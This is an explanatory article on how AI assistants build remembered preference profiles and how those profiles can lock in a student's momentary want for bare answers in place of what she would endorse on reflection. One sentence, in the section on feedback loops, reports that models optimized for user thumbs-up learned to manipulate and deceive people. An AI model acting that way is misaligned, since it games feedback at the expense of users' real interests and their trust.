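# Personalized AI assistants, remembered preferences and what users want on reflection

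## How an assistant comes to know its user's preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. On its own, such a model keeps nothing about a user between conversations. Since 2024 the companies behind the main assistants have added memory, which is information about a user that an assistant stores in one conversation and uses in later ones. Assistants use memory for personalization, which means changing their answers according to what they know or infer about the user. Over weeks of use, the stored items form a preference profile, a summary of what the user supposedly wants, likes or believes.

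An assistant's profile of its user can be right about one thing the user wants and miss another. For example, a student in her first term of statistics keeps cutting her assistant's explanations short and asking for the result. The assistant adapts, and by November it gives her little besides results. When a tutor asks at the end of term what she had wanted from the course, she says she wanted to learn statistics.

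The example is based on a case that Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* to ask what an assistant should adapt to. Their learner also repeatedly requests direct answers. An assistant that followed those requests would keep giving answers, while one that aimed to help the learner learn might offer hints instead. Their version doesn't include the tutor's question, but they do ask how systems should handle patterns that users "exhibit but might not endorse upon reflection", and they leave this open.

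### From a remark to an answer

Suppose that on a Sunday evening in October, with a problem set due the next morning, the student types that she just wants the answer and doesn't need the explanation.

In the version of memory that OpenAI launched for ChatGPT in April 2024, the model can write a note about the user during a conversation by calling an internal tool named "bio". If a user asks one evening for the answer to a problem without an explanation, the note might read "User prefers direct answers without explanation", which turns a request about one problem into a standing trait. ChatGPT stores the note separately from the chat, and according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat does not automatically delete the note.

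*It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief by Sampson and Bogen (2025) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, compares long-term memory to a filing cabinet. The developer's software files a detail away and later supplies it to the model, which itself stays the same.

Three weeks later, the student opens a new chat and asks how to compute a confidence interval. The software now has to choose which stored items are relevant to her question. Anthropic's older memory for Claude avoided this choice by condensing a user's past chats into a single summary and supplying it to every new standalone conversation, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes. Other designs search the stored items. A keyword search looks for shared words, and Ziems and colleagues caution that it may match superficial similarities and miss what the user needs. A semantic search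 turns the stored passages and the new question into long lists of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and fetches the closest passages. Fetching stored text and giving it to the model is called retrieval-augmented generation. Both kinds of search find material that resembles the question, but the resemblance doesn't show whether the user still wants what a stored note describes.

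Whatever the search returns is added to the model's context, the text it can draw on while writing a reply. The context also includes the developer's instructions and the new question, and the model bases its reply on all of this. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, an older help text, gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when they ask what to have for lunch. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 announcement of a new memory system, gives a longer example in which a user wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the model lists the standard sights and food halls, whereas with memory it plans the days around wildlife photography, treats strong air conditioning as a requirement for the hotel, and advises against the food halls on the first night because the user dislikes cramped solo seating.

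That is a good result for the traveller. The same process gives the student only the formula and the number, although this time she did not ask to leave out the explanation.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

The 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that curates memories from a user's past chats without needing a request. The 2026 system uses that process and keeps rewriting a broad summary of the user. Depending on plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI sorts the preferences it hopes to capture into instructions about how to respond, personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, such as local suggestions for someone who lives near San Francisco.

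OpenAI grades the system partly on whether replies follow such preferences. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by the company's own figures, "preference adherence" rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8%. The adherence test, as OpenAI describes it, starts from a preference that the user has expressed and checks that the reply fits, for example that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. A higher score means that ChatGPT acts more reliably on what it has learned. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT has learned the preference that the user would stand by, and for the student a better score could simply mean fewer explanations.

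The company also tests whether the assistant updates its memories as time passes, for example by changing a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. This works for facts that change on a known date, but the student's impatience on a Sunday night has no end date that the system could use to update its memory.

Anthropic's Claude used to refresh its summary of a user's chats every 24 hours. The newer version saves individual topics during the conversation, on its own or when the user tells it to remember something. Memory is on by default for individual users, both free and paying. Anthropic lists "communication preferences and working style" among the things Claude can remember, which would include a preference for direct answers. Claude does not save health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

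Google's Gemini can personalize its responses using past chats, instructions the user writes, and connected apps. 9to5Google (2026) reported that in February 2026 Google began extending the use of past chats to free users everywhere except Europe. In March 2026, a Google help page listed Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history as sources that adult subscribers in the United States could choose to connect. A profile that draws on these sources can include preferences the user never put into words.

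All three companies let users inspect or correct at least some of what their assistants remember.

### Personalization by other routes

Memory is easy to confuse with several neighbouring techniques, and they differ in where the information comes from and what it changes.

Custom instructions are text that the user writes about who they are and how the assistant should respond. The software adds this text to the context of each new conversation. If the student had written "give me a hint first and the answer only if I ask twice", she would have set a policy for herself at a time when no deadline was pressing. An intake questionnaire asks for details such as age, language, location and interests, usually when someone opens an account. Asking questions or presenting choices to find out what someone prefers is called elicitation. In both cases, the user knows that she is describing her preferences.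 With memory, she is mostly doing something else, such as finishing her homework, and the system infers her preferences from that.

User modelling infers preferences from patterns of behaviour, much as advertising and recommendation systems do. Some AI models compress these patterns into a string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen point out that it can be hard to tell which characteristics the numbers have captured, let alone show them to the user.

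Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A user rates answers or picks the better of two, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings. Doing this for one person takes a lot of data from that person and costs far more than retrieving notes. Ziems and colleagues add that the result may fit the quirks of the sample too closely. Developers therefore mostly fine-tune for groups of users or for fields such as law and medicine. Fine-tuning also gives the user less control, because she can read and delete a note that says she prefers direct answers but can't do the same with a tendency that training has spread across billions of parameters.

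### What the stored memories contain

Outsiders rarely see what assistants store. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied it by using European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their histories and donated them. Of these histories, 65 contained memories, with 2,050 entries in total.

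The researchers first checked who had started each entry by searching the message just before it for phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "save". They found one in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detected command. A keyword search might well miss a lasting request such as "from now on, keep it short", so the true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher, though probably not much higher. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar search over 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with trigger phrases in several languages and some tolerance for misspelling. They found no command for 95.36% of entries.

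Zaman and Hoque see the result as contradicting OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. Dash and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation also allows ChatGPT to save useful details unasked, and they find the practice consistent with that policy, though at odds with its emphasis on user involvement. Both studies cover the older saved-memory tool. The newer background process needs no explicit request, so there is little reason to expect its share of unrequested memories to be smaller.

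Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o to classify the content of the entries, and two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand as a check. They found psychological information (emotions, beliefs, intentions or desires) in 52% of entries. Desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals, were the most common type, appearing in 73% of these psychological entries, or nearly four in ten of all entries. Of the participants with memories, 97% had at least one desire recorded. The researchers regard desires and intentions as fairly durable, unlike passing emotions, and conclude that ChatGPT favours durable information. But they inferred this durability from the type of entry and did not ask participants later whether particular desires had lasted.

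The third finding concerns accuracy. The headline figure is that 84% of the memories are grounded in what the user had said. This figure measures word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, and the researchers counted earlier memories as part of that history. The overlap fell to 63% when they compared each memory only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they compared it only with the message that had triggered it. They take the gap as a sign that old memories may help to form new ones. They also had GPT-4o judge how well each memory followed from the full history. It rated 77% as directly stated or a fair paraphrase and 14% as a logical inference, which leaves 9% with weak support or none.

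So the record is a reasonably faithful one, on the whole. What it is faithful to is the user's words.

### How a faithful record can misstate a preference

One participant in that study typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The inference is natural and quite possibly correct, but someone making a playlist for a friend could have typed the same request. GPT-4o, as judge, called the memory weakly supported. Inferring what someone likes from what they request requires an assumption about why they want it.

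The assistant's entries also tend to leave out the circumstances of a request. Zaman and Hoque describe cases in which a user asked about a passing physical complaint and the assistant recorded an ongoing condition, such as "experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples, with personal details altered, and don't count how often this happens, but the mechanism is the same one that turned a request about one problem set into a trait. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that the same person may want directness in one setting and circumspection in another, and that no static model of preferences can capture such shifts.

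One of the invented student profiles in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a paper on learning from users' choices between pairs of answers, shows how ordinary use could mislead an assistant about a user's preferences. The student pauses lectures to try the next step herself and feels that a finished solution spoils the puzzle. But on the Sunday night before a deadline, if she already understands the idea and needs only a number, being quizzed feels to her like contempt. The profile says: "Reconstruction is the default, not a religion." An assistant that she consults mainly on Sunday nights would mistake the exception for the rule, because its logs don't include the hours she spends working things out alone.

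A wish to learn may never come up in conversation either. The student in the opening example asked for answers all term because she needed them at those moments. She gave her view of the course as a whole when a tutor asked about it. Even a complete transcript of her conversations with the assistant that term would not contain that view, so better extraction or retrieval would not have put it in her profile.

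### Stated, revealed, momentary and reflective preferences

Economists distinguish between a stated preference, which is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference, which an observer infers from the person's behaviour. For an assistant, the relevant behaviour includes clicks, ratings, repeated requests and the rewording of a question after a poor reply. Stated and revealed preferences can differ. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared them in a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who said a quality mattered favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text. Concrete complaints were more informative. People who had asked in writing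 for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. This suggests that a profile recording "wants shorter answers" has some power to predict what the user will rate highly next time.

Predicting a user's rating is different from knowing what they would stand by, because momentary wants can differ from reflective preferences. A momentary want is what a person wants at the time of asking, whether or not they would endorse it later. A reflective preference is what they would endorse after thinking it over with relevant information and experience. This second distinction applies to both what people say and what they do. "Just give me the answer" states a momentary want, while the reply to the tutor, also a stated preference, comes much closer to a reflective one. Similarly, forty requests for direct answers show something about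 what the user wanted on those forty evenings, while signing up for a harder statistics course after a summer's thought would show a more stable preference. It is therefore a mistake to assume that statements express considered views and that behaviour expresses impulses.

The student's end-of-term reply is evidence of a reflective preference, but not proof. It is easy to say she wanted to learn once the problem sets are over, and she may be saying what she thinks her tutor wants to hear. She may also have had no settled preference in October. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older psychology research for the view that people mostly form preferences about new situations by reflecting on them, rather than having them already. If so, asking the student to think about what she wants would help form her preference as well as reveal it.

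A reflective preference also differs from what is good for a person. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) found low agreement between the memory aids that learners rated as helpful and those that actually helped them learn. Even after long reflection, the student could sincerely but wrongly conclude that she learns best from worked solutions.

The idea of endorsing a want draws on a distinction that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, while a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. The student at her desk may be in a milder version of that position, wanting the answer but wishing that she wanted to work it out.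 Her second-order desire would then already exist on the Sunday night, before any tutor asks. A reflective preference may form only later, because it can depend on things she has yet to find out, such as how she will do in an exam without the assistant.

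## The case for serving the preferences users state

On that Sunday night in October, the student's assistant has her request, whatever it stored from earlier requests, and the option of asking her a question. It can't use what she will tell her tutor about the course at the end of term. On one view of personalization, it doesn't need to. The assistant should ask its user what she wants and do what she says until she says something else.

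### What words add to behaviour

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who says "I enjoy tennis articles." She may follow the professional circuit or want to fix her own serve, and neither her statement nor a record of her clicks shows which. A system that can ask could find out with one question, while one that sees only clicks has to wait for more of them.

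Words can also express wants that have left no trace in behaviour. Recommender systems, the software that picks posts or films for a user, usually rank items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours such as likes and comments. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a term for what the user has asked for:

score = behaviour-based score + w · v(user, item, request)

Here v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given her written request, and w sets how much weight the request gets relative to her past behaviour. Sample requests include a permanent ban on war films, no political content after 8pm, and respectful posts from people with different views. Someone who has never watched a long history documentary can ask for one, although nothing in her viewing history would lead a system to offer it. A stated preference can therefore be an aspiration, and asking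 people what they want can already reveal some of what they would endorse on reflection. In a small study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd reported more control and satisfaction with the method, and their engagement did not fall.

A user's reason for a preference can show when it applies, which a series of similar requests can't. If the student explained that she wants direct answers because of a deadline, the assistant could work out that the preference doesn't apply to revision in the holidays. Behaviour has also become harder to interpret because people now click and scroll deliberately to steer what they see next, as *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes.

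People don't state all their preferences, though. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with what they clicked on. The declared interests included the most-read category for 77% of readers, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists. Beyond that top category the match was poor. On average, only 23% of the categories in either a reader's declared interests or her most-read ones appeared in both. Some of the gap may be reading that people would rather not do, but click data can't show how much. Carroll and colleagues accept that users will state only a small part of what they want and that a system must infer the rest. In the workable version of the view, the system infers unstated preferences from behaviour, but whatever the user states overrides those inferences.

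### Authority and unusual needs

The argument so far treats a user's words as evidence, which better evidence could always displace. If a system could predict the student's end-of-term view with near certainty, her request on Sunday night would tell it little about that view. The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on prediction. An adult who asks for the answer to a problem is making a decision about her own evening and her own degree. She may know that she is ill, or that she will never use statistics again, and she will live with the result. The choice is hers to make even if it is unwise. She can also withdraw an instruction, but she can hardly dispute a guess about her deeper interests if the system treats her objection as another momentary want.

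*CLEAR* (2026), a design for recommender systems, similarly requires support in the user's history for interests the system infers, but not for interests she declares herself. The user also reviews the description of an inferred interest to check that she endorses it.

People seem to prefer being asked. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. They viewed personalization more favourably when it asked for judgements or stated preferences than when it drew on demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Participants in the user studies for *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) also preferred assistants that asked before taking action. Both results count against the idea that users would rather have a system infer what they want without asking, though neither settles the moral question of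 whether a user's word should be final.

Asking users what they want should matter most for people whose needs are unusual. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient with no medical background who ask the same question about lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain instructions, so an answer that suits one hinders the other. Answers fitted to the average user fail people who are far from average, and guesses based on other people's behaviour are most likely to be wrong for them too.

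The *PRISM-X* experiment gives this argument less support than one might expect. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings to a generic one, but a model fine-tuned on each person's own ratings did only marginally better than the pooled version. Both beat a model that was given a written profile of the user. It made minimal difference whether that profile held only demographic details or summarized the person's past conversations, ratings and self-written preferences. People's own statements of their preferences therefore seem to have helped very little. But those statements were a few sentences written two years earlier and condensed by GPT-4o, and nobody had asked a follow-up question. An average over 530 people could also hide a large benefit to a few.

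### Generative active task elicitation

In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method in which a language model interviews the user and chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers.

They describe what a user wants as a function f that assigns an output to every input. If the inputs are articles, the output is whether this user would like to read each one. The interview produces a specification s, which is simply the transcript. A predictor, written f̂(s), uses the transcript to guess the user's answers about new inputs. The goal is to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average across users:

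α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

C is the time and mental effort required of the user, which could be measured by the number of words she types. A is the average gap between her answers and the predictor's. The weights α and β set how much C and A count, respectively. With a large α, the system asks little and accepts more mistakes, and with a large β it keeps asking.

Earlier methods have different drawbacks. A user who labels examples can only react to the cases she is shown. Writing a prompt lets her say anything, but nobody asks about what she left out. GATE combines free text with follow-up questions, and Li and colleagues tried three kinds. The model could invent a concrete case and ask about it, such as whether the user would read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine". This may raise something she has never considered. It could ask a yes-or-no question about a general preference,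 such as whether she enjoys articles on health and wellness, which is easy to answer. Or it could ask an open question, such as which hobbies she enjoys and why, which can bring out the most but may be too broad to answer well.

The experiment had 388 participants and three domains: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text are acceptable email addresses. Each participant spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences in one domain, using one method. Most answered GPT-4's questions, and others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. All then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the transcript or paragraph and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The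 researchers measured how far and how quickly this score rose above GPT-4's score when it knew nothing about the person.

GPT-4's questions beat the user-written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when speed counted as well. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every domain. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. With only 19 to 31 people in each group, several differences were not statistically significant, including all those in the bread domain.

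The paragraph writers also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. In the article domain, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and at 3.9 afterwards. One participant in the email domain wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu" a few minutes later. In that domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information, although this may be noise.

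The .edu example complicates the argument for serving stated preferences, because the participant sincerely stated a rule and then rejected what followed from it. An assistant that had stored the rule would have kept rejecting addresses that its user accepts. The example also supports interviewing people, since a question about university addresses would have revealed the exception. In the experiment, the participant's later judgment of the concrete case counted as correct.

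### What the objective leaves out

In the formula, f stands for what the user wants, which the experiment takes to be whatever she answers a few minutes after the interview. Suppose the student tells such a system on Sunday night that she wants answers without explanations, and five minutes later approves a reply that contains only the answer. The gap A is then zero, and the system counts as having done its job perfectly, whatever she tells her tutor at the end of term.

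An hour spent thinking about why she took the course would raise the penalty C, and it would lower A only if it made her next answers easier to predict. If a question led her to change her mind for the better, f would change, but no term in the formula rewards that.

The interviews may still have prompted some reflection. Participants rated how far each method raised aspects of their preferences that they hadn't considered. They rated GPT-4's questions higher on this in the bread and email domains, which have trickier cases, than in the articles domain. But such reflection counts in the method's favor only if the predictions improve.

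Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had shifted people's judgements. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written paragraphs. The shares were close, and the researchers concluded that there was no such effect. The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 pushed people as a group in one direction, but individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out because the comparison is between different people. The paragraph writers had also just spent up to five minutes thinking about their preferences, so neither group shows what people would have said without preparation. Five minutes of questions is also much less exposure than months of use, which other trials address.

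Someone who defends the method could accept all this and ask what the target should be instead. The student might give one answer at the end of term, another after the exam and a third in five years, and somebody else would have to choose among them for her. The advantage of using her answer from Sunday night is that she has actually given it herself.

### Asking fewer and better questions

GATE gets its questions by prompting a general-purpose model, and such models are mediocre at eliciting preferences. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of problems. The models had up to five turns to find out simulated users' hidden preferences about how a solution should be explained. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the answers given after questioning fitted the user worse than a generic answer did. The models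 asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

Adapting to the user also reduced accuracy somewhat. The models solved 65.2% of problems with no personalization, 61.8% when they received the user's full preferences in advance, and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Accuracy fell most in mathematics. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

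Li, Bose and colleagues point out that a woman who wants technical vocabulary while studying for a medical exam may want plain language in an emergency, so even an assistant with a profile of her may need to ask again.

One remedy is to train the interviewer. *TO-GATE* (2025) does this by penalizing questions that prove ineffective. Bose and colleagues instead separate the problem into two parts. Their system, CAPE, first learns from many complete profiles which preferences go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then represents a new user by a hidden variable z, roughly her type, and holds a probability for each value that z might take. Every answer she gives updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. In one version of the system, the next question is the one with the largest expected information gain:

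gain = H(z) − expected H(z) after the answer

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the system asks the question that should narrow down the user's type the most. In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work. CAPE next asks about humour if the user welcomes a conversational tone, as the first does, and about formal definitions if the user rejects it, as the second does. After five questions it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and a language model writes the answer.

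Bose and colleagues score answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8 across four subject areas, against 68.5 for a much larger model that had learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). CAPE's lead was smaller over a system that asks nothing and assumes everyone has the average preferences, which scored 75.5. Five well-chosen questions therefore added about five points, and most of the score came from knowing what people in general want.

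CAPE also departs from the stated-preference view when it infers preferences it didn't ask about. Unless the system happens to ask, a user who wants detail but dislikes worked examples might get them anyway, because other people like both. The test used only simulated users, and Bose and colleagues note that real preferences can be noisy, inconsistent or changing, and that their method does not help users form preferences they have not yet considered.

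### Remembering the answers

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSessionCollab*, tested whether an assistant's memory could spare users from repeating their preferences. Each simulated user took part in 20 problem-solving sessions. Every user had three preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end of a reply, and corrected the assistant whenever it ignored one. After each session, the assistant wrote notes on what it had learned, and it received these notes at the start of the next session.

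For the largest model tested, memory raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4% and cut the corrections per session from about three to two. Part of the first gain comes from the study's design, because the simulated users ignored any reply that broke their preferences. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people might still find such a reply useful.

The researchers also tested the assistant with a written description of each user's preferences from the start, expecting this to mark the upper limit of performance. It needed fewer corrections, 1.6 per session, but solved no more problems than the assistant that had learned from being corrected. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to the learning assistant's notes, which included when a preference applied and ways to satisfy it. If they are right, an assistant can learn more about what people want from their objections to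 particular replies than from a short list of their preferences.

They then ran a study with 19 university volunteers, most of them programmers or engineering students. Each completed three consecutive sessions with memory and three without, first for coding alone and again for a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding. By the third coding session, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without, and in the mixed sessions it took 4 and 8. Average satisfaction in the third session, on a five-point scale, was 3.9 with memory and 2.6 without for coding, and 4.3 and 2.5 for the mixture.

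The study lasted about an hour and a half per person, and the researchers told participants which preferences to enforce, although participants could add their own. It is decent evidence that memory saves users from repeating themselves, but because the main preferences were assigned, it can't show whether people would stand by what the assistant remembered. Participants also found that a remembered preference worked less well than one they restated during the session, and that the assistant felt less personal when the tasks varied. A defender of stated preferences can conclude that an assistant should treat a profile as a record of what the user said before, and let what she says in the current session overrule it.

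## The case that profiles entrench momentary wants

The student can overrule her profile only on evenings when she notices its effect and minds it. Most evenings she won't, because she came for the bare answer. Critics of preference profiles argue that on those evenings the assistant makes a momentary want easier to repeat by acting on it again, so that after some months her requests partly reflect what the assistant has been giving her. Entrenchment means that a want becomes harder to change or see past because the assistant keeps acting on it.

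Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe this worry but don't oppose personalization. The benefits they list include faster help, room for different cultures and values, and a sense of owning the tool. They define an ordinary model as one that estimates p(next word | earlier words) and a personalized model as one that estimates p(next word | earlier words, user). The definition doesn't specify whether "user" means the student at her desk or the student talking to her tutor. Kirk and colleagues say they don't assume a user "would reflectively endorse" the results, particularly when the system infers preferences from behaviour. They also warn that feedback loops can amplify a person's preferences and narrow the information she gets, and they compare this to how recommender systems can make someone's taste more uniform over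 time.

### How the loop runs

The loop starts when the assistant collects information about the student. She consults it mostly when she is stuck and a deadline is close, so it records what she wants in those moments.

The assistant then records what the user wanted but not the circumstances. For example, it might turn a student's request about one problem set into a note that she prefers direct answers. From then on, it gives her answers instead of hints by default, and she has to ask when she wants a hint.

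She reacts within seconds, by typing "thanks" or tapping the thumbs-up. The exam would be a better test of the help she got, but it is months away and its result may never reach the assistant. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an extreme version of this problem, in which models optimized for users' thumbs-up learned to manipulate and deceive people to get it. The student's honest thumbs-up at eleven at night is enough to cause a milder version, without any manipulation or deception.

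Finally, she asks her next question without mentioning hints. The log now holds one more direct answer that she accepted, which looks like new evidence for the note, although the note helped produce it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe a problem that arises when a system keeps learning from people who keep reacting to it. An observer can't easily tell whether the system has learned about its users, whether the users have changed by themselves, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A system that predicts behaviour can also improve its predictions by making people more predictable, even if nobody intends it to. Other researchers have produced this effect in simulations.

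### A learning rule with a long memory

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns this way, called VARS (Vector-Adapted Retrieval Scoring). A small model reads the recent conversation and writes cards that pair a condition with an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". When the user asks something new, the system finds up to 64 candidate cards and gives the assistant the three highest-scoring ones. A card scores well if it is relevant to the question and lies close to the user's position in a mathematical space that represents both cards and users.

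Two lists of numbers, or vectors, record that position. The long-term vector L carries over from one session to the next, while the short-term vector S starts each session at zero. After every reply, the system looks through the user's next message for signs of approval or annoyance and turns them into a reward r between −1 and 1. "Thanks" and "continue" raise r, and "incorrect" and "redo" lower it. The vectors then change as follows:

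L ← L + η_L · g · (r − b) · (v − μ) / τ

S ← (1 − λ) · S + η_S · g · (r − b) · (v − μ) / τ

Here v is the average position of the cards the assistant used, and μ is the average position of all the candidates, weighted by how likely the system was to pick each one. The difference v − μ points towards the kind of card the assistant just used. The term b is a running average of this user's rewards, so only a better reaction than usual counts as positive. The factor g, between 0 and 1, is the share of credit that goes to the choice of cards. The learning rates η_L and η_S are 0.01 and 0.05, and τ, which controls how sharply the system favours high-scoring cards, is 1.

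Suppose the student types "thanks" after a bare answer, her running average b is 0, and g is 0.6, the value VARS uses when a well-received reply drew on a relevant card. L moves by 0.006 times v − μ and S by 0.03 times v − μ. With λ at 0.1, S loses a tenth of its value at each turn, so about half of its change is gone after seven turns. L doesn't decay, so it keeps its change until contrary feedback reverses it. If she goes on saying thanks, b climbs towards 1 and each further thanks adds less, but L still keeps what it has already gained.

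VARS answers one complaint about profiles, since its cards record when a preference applies. One of its simulated users wants at most three sentences after saying "quick question" and the underlying reasoning after asking "why". But the system treats a preference as universal if its condition contains a word such as "always", or has fewer than three words and no subject-specific term. It adds up to ten universal preferences to every prompt, without the ranking that would filter out irrelevant ones. The model that writes the cards also tends to extract too many preferences. It found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of the preferences it extracted were correct.

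Hao and colleagues tested VARS on 60 simulated users over 60 sessions each, using Mehri and colleagues' benchmark. The share of problems solved was 55.2%, hardly more than the 54.3% without memory, but users wrote less, about 194 tokens (words or pieces of words) per session instead of 233. Because these simulated users kept the same preferences from the first session to the last, a vector that never forgets was an advantage, and the test couldn't show entrenchment.

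### Twenty requests

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop could distort a record. In her first ten requests, the student asks for a direct answer seven times and a hint three times, so the assistant makes direct answers the default. In the next ten, she asks for a hint once and accepts the default the other nine times. The record now shows direct answers in 16 of 20 cases. Her apparent preference for them has risen from 70% to 80%, which gives an assistant that trusts the record more reason than before to leave out hints.

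This argument depends on the assumption that defaults change what users request. If the default had made no difference, she would have kept asking for hints about three times in ten, and the record would show answers 14 times out of 20, the same 70% as at the start. The record would then fairly reflect how often she wants hints, but the assistant would still be giving her answers on evenings when she would have preferred a hint.

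How the system counts silence also matters. In nine of the last ten requests, the student got a direct answer without asking for one and didn't object. If the system counted only explicit requests, it would have seven for answers and four for hints, and the share for answers would have fallen to 64%. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, treat it as a favourable sign when a user carries on without correcting the reply or repeating a preference, although their keyword method measures this only crudely.

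Even a real drop from three hints to one could have several causes. She may want hints less because she got used to answers, which is the critics' explanation. She may want them as much as ever but not bother to ask. The course may have moved on to routine calculations. The drop could also be luck, since someone who wants a hint three times in ten on average will ask for at most one hint in ten requests about 15% of the time. The record looks the same in each case. An assistant could learn more by occasionally asking her whether she wants a hint or the answer, instead of applying the default. If she still chose hints about three times in ten, the default would have hidden her wish for them without changing it.

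### Why a default might change what people ask for

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory of how this could happen. In this framework, preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour also creates preferences, and both depend on a person's abilities and on what their surroundings make easy. On average, people prefer activities that come easily to them and tend to avoid those they find mentally hard.

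Skill is the most troubling of these influences in the student's case. Working from a hint is hard in October and gets easier with practice. Because the assistant gives her answers by default, she practises less, so working from a hint is still hard in November and she has a better reason than before to ask for the answer. By then her preference for answers is sincere and suits the skills she has, but it is also partly a product of the help she got.

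People may also adopt a preference because someone tells them that it is theirs. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered participants' answers. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. A student who reads in her settings that she prefers direct answers might react similarly, although a line in a menu is a much weaker prompt than an experimenter holding what looks like her own questionnaire.

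This evidence comes from general research on behaviour, and none of it tests an assistant with memory. The effect could well be small, because asking for a hint takes a few seconds, far less effort than leaving a pension scheme or changing banks. A default can also annoy people into asking for the opposite, especially after a bad mark. The theory gives good reason to expect that the default affects requests, but it doesn't predict how much or for how long.

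### The two-self model

A system can also serve someone badly without changing her, by misreading her behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest seems to love the chips, but the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

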